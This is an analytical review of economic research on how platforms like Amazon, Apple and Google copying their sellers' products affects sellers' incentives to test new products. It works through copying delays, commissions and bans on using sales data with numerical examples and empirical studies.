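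After Google's entry, photography apps became more likely to receive a major update than entertainment apps. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (2018), the published version, reports a 9.6% increase based on 6,620 apps. In the 2016 version, the figure is a regression coefficient of 0.096 on a monthly probability, which means 9.6 percentage points. That is more than five times the average rate, since the average app had a major update in only 1.8% of months. The size is hard to trust because, according to a footnote, developers release a major update about every two months, while a rate of 1.8% a month implies one every four or five years.

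Foerderer and colleagues considered two explanations. They found little support for the first, that developers were racing to keep up with Google, because apps' ratings didn't fall after Google's entry and developers whose ratings did worse were no more likely to release an update. The second is that Photos drew attention to photography apps in general, bringing their developers more users and more suggestions. Photography apps did get more reviews, and accounting for this increase reduces the estimated effect from 7.1 to 4.5 points in the regressions that test this explanation. Some of the link between reviews and updates may run the other way, since a major update can itself attract users who write reviews.

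With such a spillover, the seller's product would earn more after the platform entered, contrary to the model's assumption, so the prospect of entry could make a test more attractive. In the published study, the effect was strongest for larger and more diversified developers, so a developer with one small app may not have gained much.

Updating an existing app is also much less risky than launching a new product. Foerderer and colleagues looked for new apps too, using Google's monthly lists of leading new and recently updated apps. After Google released Photos, more apps joined the photography lists than the lists for other categories. But the lists combine new apps with updated ones, so this could be the same increase in updates measured another way.

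### New apps in markets that Apple entered

Leyden's study covers many more cases, 22 in all, in which Apple added an app or feature that competed with developers' apps between September 2016 and April 2021. Developers call this "Sherlocking", after Apple's search product Sherlock, which took over the functions of a third-party app named Watson. In 10 of the cases Apple released a separate app, such as Translate or Measure, and in the other 12 it built the function into the iPhone's operating system.

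For each entry, Leyden used a language model to find apps whose descriptions resembled Apple's product, and compared them with similar apps on Google Play, where Apple had not entered. Over the nine months after an entry, the number of new third-party apps in the market was about 22% lower than the comparison implied. The number of apps that left did not change detectably.

Existing apps also became less likely to be free, mainly when Apple built the function into the operating system. In those cases the share of free apps fell by 7.6 percentage points, compared with almost no change when Apple released a separate app. Leyden suggests that Apple's free product takes over the ad-supported part of the market, so developers charge the customers who still prefer their apps. These results are averages over very different markets, and in many of them Leyden found no effect on most outcomes.

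The fall in new apps is the best available evidence that a platform's entry into a market discourages testing there. But the data include a new app only if it reached the top 200 of a download or revenue ranking for at least one day. Developers may have tried fewer apps, or they may have tried just as many and fewer reached the top 200. The data also don't show what developers who stayed out of the market did instead. They could have made apps for markets that Apple had not entered, as the developers in Wen and Zhu's study did, in which case the total number of tests might not have fallen.

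Other studies of app stores find effects in different directions. Jamison, Tęcza and Wang (2023), in *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace*, find that Apple's own apps benefit other developers and encourage innovation, but report a different pattern on Android. Leyden summarizes a study by Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi (2024) of Apple's release of its Files app in 2017. Developers who sold only through Apple's store put more effort into their competing apps, while those who also sold on Google Play moved their effort there. A seller's response thus depends partly on whether it can sell in another marketplace, which sellers in Seo and colleagues' model cannot do.

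### How much Amazon's own products take from sellers

Apps cost almost nothing to supply once they exist, and platforms often give their own away. Physical goods are closer to products A and B, and the evidence suggests that Amazon usually takes far less than all of the income from them.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, recruited American shoppers in 2023 and had them install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, it hid all of Amazon's own brands on Amazon's website. These shoppers switched to products with similar prices, ratings and delivery times, without searching any longer or going to other shops. The products they chose had far fewer reviews, so Amazon's brands appear to take some sales from less established products, though not necessarily from new ones.

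However, Amazon's brands made up only 2.5% of the participants' purchases. That average could hide large losses for a few sellers, such as a maker of folding bicycle trailers whose design Amazon copied. The experiment ran for eight weeks, and Farronato and colleagues did not try to measure how Amazon's brands affect the introduction of new products.

*Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace* (Crawford, Courthoud and colleagues, 2022) uses records of every sale in the Home & Kitchen department of Amazon's German marketplace from July 2016 to May 2021. It examines products that a single outside merchant introduced and Amazon later began to sell too. In these cases Amazon sells the identical item instead of launching its own version, so the seller faces a closer competitor than in ordinary copying.

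In the 40 weeks after Amazon began selling a product that outside merchants already sold, Crawford and colleagues found slightly lower prices but no effect on the merchants' total revenue, the quantity they sold or the number of merchants. Amazon's sales were typically 3% to 7% of the merchants' sales before it entered, and in 40% of cases it had stopped selling the product by the end of the period. Its own brands typically sold 1% to 10% as much as competing products had sold before Amazon introduced the brands.

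If sellers lose that little, then under the model copying should hardly change what they test. But Crawford and colleagues left out cases in which Amazon entered early in a product's life, because an early surge in demand could both attract Amazon and raise everyone's sales. This exclusion is sensible, but it removes the cases in which the model predicts the most harm. Amazon supplied the data and paid the researchers for their time, though they state that it had no role in the design, analysis or writing.

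Crawford and colleagues also found that merchants who had previously introduced a successful product introduced fewer new ones after Amazon began selling it. The researchers attribute this to regression to the mean, because merchants selected for a recent success would probably have been less successful afterwards whatever Amazon did. In support of this, they found an even larger fall when a big outside merchant entered instead of Amazon. This shows that the fall isn't peculiar to Amazon, but competition may still have contributed, because losing customers to any big rival might discourage a small merchant just as much.

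Other research on Amazon is less reassuring for sellers. According to Leyden's summary, Zhu and Liu (2018) found that Amazon chooses successful products to sell in competition with the original sellers, which raises demand for the products but discourages those sellers from growing on the platform. Bramante's doctoral thesis finds that Amazon's entry in the United States tends to lower prices and puts existing sellers under significant pressure.

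These comparisons cannot show how much the general prospect of copying reduces testing. Every seller on Amazon knows that the company may enter their market, even if it hasn't so far. If that knowledge makes all sellers a little less willing to pay for a risky test, a study that compares those whose markets Amazon has entered with those whose markets it hasn't will find no effect.

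## How a platform chooses its copying delay and commission

A platform that copies a seller's successful products sooner earns more from each one, but it may leave the seller with too little reason to test new products. Seo and colleagues show how a platform that foresees the seller's response can find its best policy without checking every possible one. They assume the platform keeps to the policy it announces.

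### Four delays worth comparing

Take the seller with one safe product, A, and one risky product, B, and suppose the platform charges no commission. The platform then earns nothing until it copies a good product. If a test in period t reveals a high income of H per period, copying after T periods is worth this much to the platform today:

Hδ^(t+T) ÷ (1 − δ)

Here δ is the platform's discount factor, 0.95, and the first period is t = 0. A good A tested in the first period and copied after four periods is worth 100 × 0.815 × 20, or about 1,629.

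The seller behaves the same way at every delay from four periods to seven. A platform that waited five periods instead of four would get the same tests but collect its income later, so its expected payoff would fall from 1,080 to 1,013. Waiting longer also lowers the payoff within each of the other ranges of delay where the seller's behavior stays the same, so the platform only needs to compare the shortest delay in each range.

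| Copying delay | Platform's income from A | Platform's income from B | Platform's total | All sales, by seller and platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 0 | 950 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 815 | 265 | 1,080 | 1,826 |
| 8 | 663 | 428 | 1,092 | 2,094 |
| 16 | 373 | 352 | 725 | 2,072 |
| No copying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,940 |

All amounts are averages in today's money at the platform's discount factor, and rounding accounts for the small mismatch in the third row.

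The platform does best by waiting eight periods before copying. Compared with a delay of four, it loses 151 on A because it takes over later, but gains 163 on B because the seller now tests B even when A disappoints. The platform's net gain is about 1%. The seller gains much more, earning 513 instead of 378, and total sales are 15% higher.

With a margin this thin, the answer depends on how patient the platform is.

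| Platform's discount factor | Delay of 1 | Delay of 4 | Delay of 8 | Delay of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | **450** | 414 | 330 | 144 |
| 0.93 | 664 | **694** | 638 | 359 |
| 0.95 | 950 | 1,080 | **1,092** | 725 |
| 0.97 | 1,617 | 1,998 | **2,223** | 1,739 |

A delay of eight periods is best only if the platform's discount factor is above about 0.948, just below the 0.95 that Seo and colleagues chose. If the discount factor is below about 0.92, the platform copies after one period and the seller never tests B. A platform with the same discount factor as the seller would also copy after one period.

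### Finding the best policy with more products

With more products, the platform can use the Gittins index to work out where the seller's behaviour changes. Seo and colleagues identify three kinds of boundary:

- The seller is indifferent between testing a product and not testing it.
- The seller is indifferent between keeping a product that has disappointed and testing another.
- The seller is indifferent between two untested products.

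These boundaries divide the possible policies into regions, and within a region the seller makes the same choice in every situation. Copying sooner then always benefits the platform, which takes over each success earlier and also sees the seller start its next test earlier. Charging a higher commission benefits it too, until the policy crosses a boundary. The search therefore goes as follows:

1. Calculate the boundaries from the products' costs, odds and incomes.
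2. Divide the possible policies into regions.
3. In each region, list the corner points, meaning the policies at which the platform cannot shorten a delay or raise the commission without giving up some of the other or leaving the region.
4. Calculate the platform's payoff at each corner by following the seller through every possible sequence of results, and pick the highest.

For A and B, the candidate delays are 1, 4, 8 and 16. The first is the shortest possible delay, and the other three are the delays at which behaviour changes, rounded up.

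A market with M products has at most M boundaries of the first kind, M(M − 1) of the second and half as many of the third, or 22 in total for four products and 14,950 for a hundred. If one delay applies to every product, the policies lie along a line and the boundaries are points on it, so the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of products. Growth is still polynomial if the platform also sets a single commission. If the platform sets a separate delay for each product, each product adds a dimension and the number of regions grows exponentially. With just two possible delays for each of 30 products, the platform would have more than a billion combinations to compare.

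The platform also needs to know every product's testing cost and odds of success before anyone has tested it. It can hardly know these for a product nobody has thought of yet, so in practice it could at best set its policy by category.

### Adding a commission

A platform that charges a commission earns something from a good product both before and after copying it. Before, it takes a fraction α of the income for T periods, which is worth αHδ^t(1 − δ^T) ÷ (1 − δ). Afterwards it takes everything, which is worth Hδ^(t+T) ÷ (1 − δ). Together these come to

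Hδ^t × [α + (1 − α)δ^T] ÷ (1 − δ)

The formula printed in Seo and colleagues' paper has 1 − δ^T in the second part where δ^T belongs. This must be a slip, because under the printed formula a platform with no commission would earn more the longer it waited to copy, and the paper later states the opposite. For a good A tested in the first period and copied after three periods, with a commission of 20%, the correct formula gives 1,772 and the printed one gives 342. The paper's reported payoffs at that delay and commission match the correct formula.

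### Three safe products and one risky one

Seo and colleagues apply the method to two markets of four products each. The first has three products like A and one like B. In the table, they use "buyers" to mean the discounted revenue from everything the seller and the platform sell.

| Policy | Platform | Seller | Buyers | Products tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying, no commission | 0 | 865 | 2,174 | 2.38 |
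| Best common delay: 3 | 2,332 | 514 | 3,447 | 3 |
| Best delay and commission: 4 and 40% | 2,633 | 292 | 3,285 | 3 |
| Commission capped at 20%: delay 3, commission 20% | 2,555 | 386 | 3,447 | 3 |
| Best separate delays: 3 for each A, 8 for B | 2,724 | 525 | 3,967 | 4 |

Some of these figures differ by 1% or 2% from what the formulas give, probably because they are averages from simulation.

Without a commission, a seller whose first A disappoints will try the next one only if the delay is at least three periods. With a delay of two, it would settle for 50 per period. A commission makes the seller more inclined to settle. In this market, the highest commission at which the seller will still try the next A is 1 − 2/m, where m is the discounted number of periods for which the seller has a good product to itself. That is 26% with a delay of three and nearly 42% with a delay of four, so the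 platform can charge about 15 percentage points more if it waits one more period before copying.

The platform could go further in the same direction. The next table lists the highest whole-number commission for each delay at which the seller still tests all three safe products, calculated from the index and payoff formulas.

| Copying delay | Commission | Platform | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 2,622 | 352 |
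| 4 | 41% | 2,651 | 286 |
| 5 | 51% | 2,646 | 239 |
| 6 | 57% | 2,611 | 212 |

The platform's payoff changes by less than 2% across these policies, while the seller's falls by 40%. The model therefore gives little guidance on the commission a platform would choose in practice, since almost any small factor it omits could move the answer from 26% to 57%. The table also shows that checking a finite number of corners is enough only if the search has a cut-off, because the highest workable commission keeps rising towards 80% as the delay grows. However, the platform's payoff starts falling long before a cut-off is needed.

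### What a cap on commission does

Under a 20% commission cap, the platform loses 3% of its payoff and the seller gains 32%. The buyers' payoff rises by 5% because the platform copies sooner, so the seller gets to its next test sooner. In Seo and colleagues' results, the seller tests three products with or without the cap and only the timing changes, although they describe caps as boosting exploration.

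The platform's response also reduces the seller's gain from the cap. If the delay had stayed at four periods, a 20% commission would have left the seller with about 431. Instead, the seller gets 386 because the platform, unable to charge more, shortens the delay to three periods.

Two models in which prices adjust also give reasons to regulate commissions, though neither addresses the decision to test a new product. In *Retailer-led Marketplaces*, Hervas-Drane and Shelegia study a retailer that opens its website to competing sellers, and find that regulating its fees has more potential to raise welfare than the other interventions they consider. In *Platform Equilibrium*, Eden, Ma and Parkes (2023) assume that prices settle where supply meets demand. If the platform sets the commission that earns it the most, they can guarantee only that the total gains from trade are within a logarithmic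 factor of the best possible, and this guarantee weakens as the market grows.

### One safe product and three risky ones

The second market has one product like A and three like B.

| Policy | Platform | Seller | Buyers | Products tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying, no commission | 0 | 876 | 2,510 | 2.9 |
| Best common delay: 8 | 1,814 | 551 | 3,098 | 4 |
| Best delay and commission: 8 and 8% | 1,921 | 485 | 3,098 | 4 |
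| Best separate delays: 1 for A, 7 for each B | 2,205 | 354 | 3,259 | 4 |
| No delay below 5: 5 for A, 8 for each B | 2,004 | 492 | 3,217 | 4 |

The platform now charges only 8%. At a delay of eight periods, a seller with a disappointing A would stay with it if the commission were above 8.3%, leaving the three risky products untested. Seo and colleagues conclude that platforms charge less where success depends on risky innovation than where demand is predictable.

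A platform could earn almost as much with a higher commission, though, if it also waited longer. By the same formulas, it would earn 1,910 by waiting nine periods and charging 16%, or 1,893 by waiting ten periods and charging 22%. Both payoffs are within 2% of the best. In the risky market, the seller needs enough income to pay for failed tests, and a platform can provide that with a low commission or a longer delay.

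### Different delays for different products

Setting a separate copying delay for each product lets the platform copy cheap, safe products quickly while protecting expensive ones for longer. In the two-product example, the platform earns 1,413 with a delay of one period for A and seven for B, which is 29% more than it earns with the best single delay for both.

The short delay for A brings the platform's income forward and cuts A's index to 45.5, just below B's 48.1, so the seller tests B first. With a common delay, B would need 16 periods of protection to be tested first. The platform gets the risky test immediately and gives up only seven periods of income from it. This gain comes mostly at the expense of the seller, whose expected income falls to 293, from 513 under the common delay of eight periods.

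The same thing happens in the market with three risky products, where separate delays raise the platform's payoff by 22% and cut the seller's by 36%. In the market with three safe products, everyone gains. The safe products keep their three-period delay, and B, which the seller would otherwise never test, gets an eight-period one. Whether separate delays hurt a seller thus depends on whether the platform uses them to protect risky products for longer or safe products for less time.

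A minimum delay of five periods restores much of the seller's lost income in the second market, raising it from 354 to 492. With five periods of protection, A's index rises to 70.6, above the 55.6 for B with eight periods, so the seller goes back to testing the safe product first. The rule is meant to protect innovators, but it postpones the riskiest tests and slightly lowers the buyers' figure. Requiring a single delay for all products would raise the seller's income further, to 551, but would be worse for buyers than the minimum by this measure.

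### Whether the platform wants what buyers want

Seo and colleagues conclude that for a sufficiently forward-looking platform, maximizing revenue largely aligns with promoting product diversity and consumer welfare. In both markets, the platform's preferred policies lead to more tests and more sales than a ban on copying would. How strongly this result supports their conclusion depends on what the model measures and what it leaves out.

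The buyers' figure is revenue, which is a poor measure of how much buyers gain. Someone who values a trailer at $60 and buys it for $50 gains $10, but the figure records $50. If the price rose to $55 and they still bought it, their gain would fall to $5 while the figure rose to $55. The figure also includes the platform's own income. In the market with three safe products and a common delay, 2,332 of the 3,447 credited to buyers is money the platform receives from its copies. Both columns count this income, so some of their agreement comes from how they are defined.

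Much of the measured gain from copying comes from the assumption that a seller can offer only one product at a time. When the platform takes over a good product, that product stays on sale and the seller can offer another. If the seller in the first market could instead offer all four products together, then without copying it would test them all at once, and total sales would be worth 5,300. With copying, a platform choosing a common delay would wait four periods, just long enough to make B worth testing, and sales would again be worth 5,300. The platform would still have a reason to protect the risky product, but its copying would add nothing for buyers.

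Whether the platform is forward-looking matters more in some markets than in others. With three safe products, a platform with a discount factor of 0.9 would still wait three periods. With three risky ones, it would shorten its delay from eight periods to four if its discount factor fell below about 0.92. The seller would then test 2.5 products on average, fewer than the 2.9 it tests without copying. So the agreement weakens in the market where testing is most expensive.

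The model also holds prices fixed. In a real market, a copy might undercut the original, which would help buyers and reduce what the platform can collect. Even before a copy appears, sellers may raise prices to hide how popular their products are and keep the platform from entering, as Lam and Liu find in *Data Usage and Strategic Pricing*. In a model by Etro, who was consulting for Amazon at the time, if demand for a platform's own products is less price-sensitive, the platform charges a lower commission than one that sells no products of its own, and consumers gain. The opposite happens if demand is more price-sensitive. Because prices are fixed, we can't tell from the model's result for buyers which of these effects would occur.

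A seller can keep some of its sales after the platform copies its product. *Can Third-Party Sellers Benefit from a Platform's Entry to the Market?* models a seller that competes with the platform and still pays it commission. Both can gain from the platform's entry if the platform's own market potential is moderate and its entry brings the seller enough new customers. A platform in that position would have less reason to delay copying, because its entry would do less to discourage the seller from testing another product.

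### Which products Amazon chose to sell

The model predicts that a platform copies successes and gives longer protection to products that are costly to develop. Zhu and Liu partly tested this in *Competing with Complementors* (2018). In June 2013 they recorded 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon's US site, from departments such as toys, sports, home goods and electronics. Ten months later, Amazon itself was selling 4,852 (3%) of them.

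As the model assumes, Amazon was more likely to start selling successful products, those with higher sales and better reviews. The odds of entry were 18% higher for a product with twice the price and 22% higher for one with twice as many sellers. Together, the recorded characteristics explain only a small part of the pattern of entry, with a pseudo-R² of 0.05.

The evidence on costly products is weaker. Zhu and Liu measured how much effort a product required by counting sellers' answers to shoppers' questions, and found that Amazon was less likely to start selling a product itself if sellers answered more questions about it. But products received an average of only about one answer every six years, and the estimated effect is only twice its standard error. Answering questions also takes effort for as long as the product is sold, whereas a seller pays for a prototype once. Zhu and Liu acknowledge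 that they cannot tell whether Amazon was preserving sellers' incentive to make the effort or simply avoiding the work. Only the first explanation resembles a platform that delays copying to encourage tests.

The study only partly supports Seo and colleagues, who cite it as showing that Amazon enters categories like toys and games but avoids high-cost ones. Amazon entered 3.6% of the toys and none of the 306 computer products, but it entered musical instruments at twice the rate of toys, and within categories it preferred more expensive products. Zhu and Liu suspect that the differences between categories reflect Amazon's history. For instance, a partnership that made Toys "R" Us the site's only toy seller until 2006 may have delayed Amazon's own entry into toys.

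Commissions on Amazon also varied by category at the time, from 6% for computers to 45% for accessories to its Kindle devices. Zhu and Liu attribute this to competition and bargaining power, since Amazon charged little where sellers' margins were thin. They argue that Amazon can treat products within a category differently by choosing which ones to sell itself, which a single commission rate doesn't allow. Separate delays give the platform the same advantage in the model.

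The model fits less well with what happened after Amazon began selling the products. Their prices were similar to those of comparable products that Amazon had not started selling, so the model's assumption of fixed prices may not be far wrong here. But delivery became cheaper and the products rose in the sales rankings, which suggests that buyers gained in a way the model leaves out. Many of the original sellers also kept competing with Amazon. Half had stopped offering the product by the second survey, compared with 44% for comparable products.

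In the model, a seller whose product the platform copies moves on to another product. Zhu and Liu found that sellers affected by Amazon's entry instead cut the number of products they offered by about 21% relative to unaffected sellers. (They report 24.1%, which is the change in logarithms.) This is evidence against the idea that entry leads sellers to test more products, but it is not conclusive, because many of these sellers were resellers with thousands of listings, and dropping a listing is different from deciding not to develop a product. The study also does not show how long Amazon waited to enter after a product succeeded, so it cannot be used to estimate an optimal delay.

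### Copying to attract buyers

Zhu and Liu interpret the entry pattern as an effort to capture more value from successful products. Etro (2023), in *e‐Commerce platforms and self‐preferencing*, reads the same study as a sign that Amazon enters mainly to attract more customers to the marketplace. High sales, good reviews and low shipping costs would make a product attractive for either purpose. Zhu's later survey of the research, *Friends or foes?* (2019), finds that platforms' motives go beyond capturing value and that the effects on sellers vary by setting.

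The newer German data fit Etro's reading better. Crawford and colleagues also examined what predicted Amazon's decisions to start selling existing products, and judged the pattern more consistent with making the marketplace attractive than with taking sellers' profits. They disclose that Amazon had to check the paper for confidential information and approve it before release.

Seo and colleagues model a single platform whose decisions cannot increase demand, so their model leaves out copying to attract buyers. *Hybrid Platform Competition* (Li, Li and Luo, 2026) studies rival platforms and finds that they introduce their own products mainly for this purpose. Such a platform might copy a popular product early and sell it at a low price, even after a delay that would be ruled out by Seo and colleagues' calculation, if the extra visitors bought enough from other sellers.

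## When the platform cannot commit, and rules on its use of sales data

In the two-product example, the platform does best by promising to wait eight periods before copying. But once the seller has found that the safe product A sells well, the platform would rather break that promise. Copying A in the next period earns it seven extra periods of income, worth 603 at that point. A seller who no longer trusts the platform won't test the risky product B, which costs the platform about 371 and leaves it with a net gain of 232.

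Copying early may hurt the platform if other sellers are watching. A newcomer who expects copying after eight periods is worth 1,092 to the platform, and one who expects it after one period is worth 950. The platform therefore loses 142 for each newcomer who comes to expect early copying, and two such newcomers are enough to outweigh the gain from copying early. This gives a marketplace with a steady flow of new sellers some reason to wait as promised.

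Sellers can punish a broken promise only if they recognise that it was broken. Choi, Kim and Mukherjee (2024), in *"Sherlocking" and Platform Information Policy*, point out that Apple took over the functions of the Watson app by updating Sherlock, a product it already had, instead of releasing a copy. A promise not to copy would be hard to enforce against a company that can add the same functions to an existing product.

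### The best products stay away

Choi and colleagues study a platform that copies a product whenever copying is profitable. Unlike the seller who tests A or B, the seller in their model knows before listing its product how much the product will earn. The platform learns this from the product's sales.

The following example uses their formulas, with costs and timing from one of their illustrations. A seller's product is equally likely to earn anything from 0 to 100 units over its life. Developing and listing it costs 40. After the first 15% of the product's life, the platform can pay 40 to launch a copy, which takes all remaining sales. The platform sets its commission once, at the start.

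No seller lists a product that it expects the platform to copy, because even the best product earns only 15 before the copy appears. The platform gains less from copying when its commission is high, because it gives up commission on the seller's sales.

| Commission | Products that sellers list, by lifetime earnings | Share of sellers who list | Share if copying were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
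| 20% | 50 to 59 | 9% | 50% |
| 39.4% | 66 to 78 | 12% | 34% |
| 52.9% | 85 to 100 | 15% | 15% |

With a 20% commission, a seller whose product would earn 55 lists it, but a seller whose product would earn 95 stays away. The marketplace loses its best products, and its sales records don't show what is missing.

This depends on sellers knowing before a test which products will be hits. A seller who knows only the probability of a hit can't hold back just the hits. For that seller, the threat of copying lowers the average return on a test, as it does for A and B.

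### A high commission as a promise

If the platform could credibly promise not to copy products, it would charge a commission of 39.4%. Because it can't, it charges 52.9%, the rate at which even the best product isn't worth copying. That product will earn another 85, and the platform would receive 45 of this in commission without copying it. Copying would bring the platform the other 40, but making the copy also costs 40. Sellers can see that the platform would gain nothing by copying, so they don't have to trust it.

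The high commission deters all sellers whose products would earn less than 85, so the share of sellers who list falls from 34% to 15%, and the platform's average income per potential seller falls from 11.1 to 7.3. The platform would get only 3.3 if it charged 39.4% and lost the best sellers.

Muthers and Wismer (2022) argue in *Why Do Platforms Charge Proportional Fees?* that a fee based on revenue gives the platform less reason to compete with its own sellers, which makes the marketplace more attractive to join.

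The argument fails if the people who decide what to copy don't care about lost commission. If the platform judged its product division only on its own profit, the division would copy any product with lifetime earnings above 47, whatever the commission. By the same formulas, the platform's best commission would then be about 8%, and fewer than 4% of sellers would list.

Copying must also cost nearly as much as developing the original. That seems doubtful when the platform can buy a finished product and take it apart. If a copy cost 34 or less instead of 40, the platform would copy every product worth listing, and no seller would list at any commission.

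Real marketplaces have many sellers and mostly charge much less than 52.9%, so at least one assumption in this example must be too harsh. A likely one is that a copy takes all of the seller's remaining sales. Crawford and colleagues' German data suggest that Amazon usually takes a far smaller share of them.

The assumption of a fixed commission is more realistic. Choi and colleagues note that Apple has kept its standard commission at 30% since its App Store opened, with a reduced rate of 15% for sellers with annual revenue below $1 million, and that Amazon's rates within each category have stayed the same. The model depends on this stability, because a platform that could raise its commission after a product succeeded wouldn't need to copy the product.

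### Knowing less on purpose

A platform that can't convince sellers it won't copy their products may still be able to make a believable promise to limit the sales data it gives its product division. Choi and colleagues argue that a court could check which sales records the marketplace division shared with the product division, even where it couldn't tell whether a new product was an imitation.

If the platform could promise an exact chance of copying for each product, its best policy in the example would be to charge a 35.8% commission and never copy a product with earnings below 73. Above that level, the chance of copying would rise with earnings, from 18% to 44%, and each of these sellers would just break even. Because the platform would take its share from the best sellers by copying, it could charge everyone a lower commission, and 38% of sellers would list, more than when copying is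 impossible.

The platform can try to get the same result with a filter. The marketplace division looks at the sales records and marks each product either "copy" or "leave alone", using the chances above. The product division sees only the mark. It will respect "leave alone" if the products with that mark aren't worth copying on average. The ordinary products in that group lower the average, which keeps the hits among them from being copied.

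In the example, there are too few ordinary products to keep the "leave alone" group's average below the level at which copying is profitable. At a commission of 35.8%, products in that group earn 79 on average, and copying is profitable above 73. The division would copy them all, and sellers would foresee it. The platform can make the filter work by raising its commission to 44.6%. Copying is then profitable only above 85, which is also the group's average, so the division gains nothing on average by copying these products.

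| What restrains the platform | Commission | Share of sellers who list | Platform's income per potential seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its commission | 52.9% | 15% | 7.3 |
| A legal ban on using sales data | 45.9% | 26% | 10.4 |
| Its own filter | 44.6% | 28% | 10.8 |
| A ban on copying | 39.4% | 34% | 11.1 |
| An exact promise for each product | 35.8% | 38% | 11.7 |

A ban on copying works better than the filter here, even for the platform, but in other cases the ban does harm. Suppose a test costs 35 and the platform can copy a product only after 30% of the product's life has passed. The filter works without any increase in commission, and the platform charges 42%. A ban on copying would raise the commission to 44% and reduce the share of sellers who list from 40% to 38%. Choi and colleagues find no general ranking of the ban and the filter.

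Under a ban on using sales data, the platform can still copy products without that data. It can also infer something about a product from the seller's decision to list it. At a commission of 39.4%, listed products would earn 83 on average, and copying is profitable when expected earnings exceed 78. The platform would therefore copy every product, so no seller would list one. It has to raise the commission to 45.9% to make copying without sales data unprofitable. The 2024 draft gives the same commission under a data ban as under a ban on copying, which doesn't hold for these numbers. According to the version published in *Management Science* in 2025, a ban on sharing data between divisions can raise the commission and keep sellers out.

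The legal ban does slightly worse than the platform's own filter, but it nearly doubles the number of sellers who list compared with no filter at all. It is therefore most useful when nobody believes the platform's internal rules. At any commission below 52.9%, if every seller expects the platform to copy blind, none of them lists, so nothing happens to correct the belief.

### Hiding a hit

The platform in that model always sees how good a listed product is. *Firm Strategies in the "Mid Tail" of Platform-Based Retailing* (Jiang, Jerath and Srinivasan, 2011) considers a seller who can hide this from the platform by selling less. The seller chooses how much effort to put into service, and the platform can't observe that effort. Poor service can reduce a high-demand product's sales to those of an ordinary one.

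A seller can earn more by giving poor service at first, so that the platform doesn't copy its product. Suppose a folding bicycle trailer would sell 1,000 units a year with good service and 400 with slow replies and late delivery. An ordinary trailer also sells 400, and the platform copies any trailer that sells more than that in its first year. The seller makes a profit of $5 per unit. With good service from the start, it makes $5,000 in the first year and nothing after the platform copies the trailer. With poor service in the first year and good service in the second, it makes $7,000 over the two years.

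The platform loses from this too. At a commission of $2 per unit, it would earn $4,000 over the two years if it had no right to copy and the seller had nothing to hide. With the right to copy, it earns $2,800 and never identifies the hit product. Jiang and colleagues show that a platform can be better off without the option to sell the product itself. First-year buyers can also lose, because they get the poor service.

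Sellers with high demand and sellers with low demand can both gain from the threat of copying. The platform sets its fee with sellers' likely behaviour in mind, and the threat can lead it to choose a lower fee. The saving in commission may outweigh a seller's risk of being copied.

A seller may be tempted both to inflate its sales to reach a ranking target and to hide demand by selling less, because low sales reduce its exposure and high sales can lead the platform to copy its product. A platform that uses the same sales records to rank products and to choose which ones to copy therefore makes those records less reliable for both purposes.

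### When a ban on data leads to more tests

Even a platform that keeps its word may copy more than a regulator would like. Madsen and Vellodi (*Insider Imitation*, 2025) ask whether banning such a platform from using sales data would lead to more new products. In their model, neither the platform nor the sellers know a product's demand before launch. Sellers know the cost of their own tests, but the platform knows only the range of likely costs. The platform announces which products it will copy and when, and sellers then decide whether to test.

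Without regulation, the platform's best policy is to immediately copy every product with demand above some level and never copy the rest. Copying a hit costs about the same as copying a mediocre product but brings in much more, so the platform can take a given amount from sellers at the lowest cost by copying a few big successes.

The effect of a ban depends on how demand varies between products, as the two markets below show with invented numbers. In both, an average product earns its seller 100 over its life if nobody copies it, and nothing if it is copied. Copying an average product brings the platform 60, and this amount rises and falls in proportion to a product's demand. Each copy costs the platform 30. The platform also earns 10 in commission from an average product. Sellers' testing costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so if sellers expect to earn 70, 70% of them test.

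- In the market for hits, one product in ten would earn 800 and the others about 22 each.
- In the middling market, one product in five would earn 150 and the others 87.5 each.

Without regulation, the platform copies about half of the hits in the first market. This takes 41% of what sellers could expect to earn, so 59% of them test. In the second market, it copies all of the better products and none of the others, and 70% of sellers test. Under a data ban, the platform can't tell products apart, so it copies a third of them at random in both markets. The ban raises the share of sellers who test to 67% in the market for hits and lowers it to 67% in the middling one.

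Madsen and Vellodi explain this with two effects. The average effect is that the platform earns less from each test when it has to copy products without using sales data. Its income per test falls from 33 to 20 in the market for hits, and from 22 to 20 in the middling market. This effect always works against testing, because it gives the platform less reason to encourage sellers to test.

The marginal effect is that the ban makes it cheaper for the platform to leave sellers a little more money. Without the ban, the platform gains 56 cents, after the cost of copying, for every dollar a seller loses when its hit is copied. Under the ban, a random copy gains the platform only 30 cents per dollar. In this market, the marginal effect outweighs the average effect.

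In the middling market, the platform stops copying when it runs out of better products, because copying an ordinary one would bring in only 26 cents per dollar. Under the ban, the platform picks the next product to copy at random, which brings in 30 cents per dollar. This gives it more reason to keep copying, so both effects reduce testing.

Madsen and Vellodi prove that a ban on the platform's use of sales data lowers innovation where most demand is for middling products, and raises it where enough demand is for big hits. In markets between these two cases, a ban can raise or lower innovation. Product B is closer to the kind of product a ban would help, and product A is closer to the kind it might not help.

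Their result also assumes that copying an average product is profitable. If a copy cost 70 in the example instead of 30, a platform without data would lose money by copying products at random, so it would stop copying and every seller would test. Madsen and Vellodi set this case aside as too easy. They have in mind product categories where public information, such as sales ranks and reviews, has already made the platform optimistic. A ban on using private data looks most attractive in categories with little public information.

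### Why a delay can beat a ban

Madsen and Vellodi also propose what they call a data patent, which bars the platform from looking at a new product's sales data for a fixed time after launch. After that, the platform may use the data freely. As under a ban, it can still copy the product at any time without seeing its sales data.

| Rule | Sellers who test in the market for hits | Sellers who test in the middling market |
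|---|---|---|
| No rule | 59% | 70% |
| Permanent ban on using data | 67% | 67% |
| Data patent of the best length | 82% | 75% |

A permanent ban on using sales data gives the platform no reason to wait before copying products, since it will never know more than it does on the first day. A data patent gives it a reason to wait, because it will eventually see the data, and this protects sellers in the meantime. In the market for hits, the platform would rather wait and copy only the hits than pay for random copies now. Under a data patent of the best length, the platform takes 18% of what sellers could expect to earn, compared with 33% under the permanent ban.

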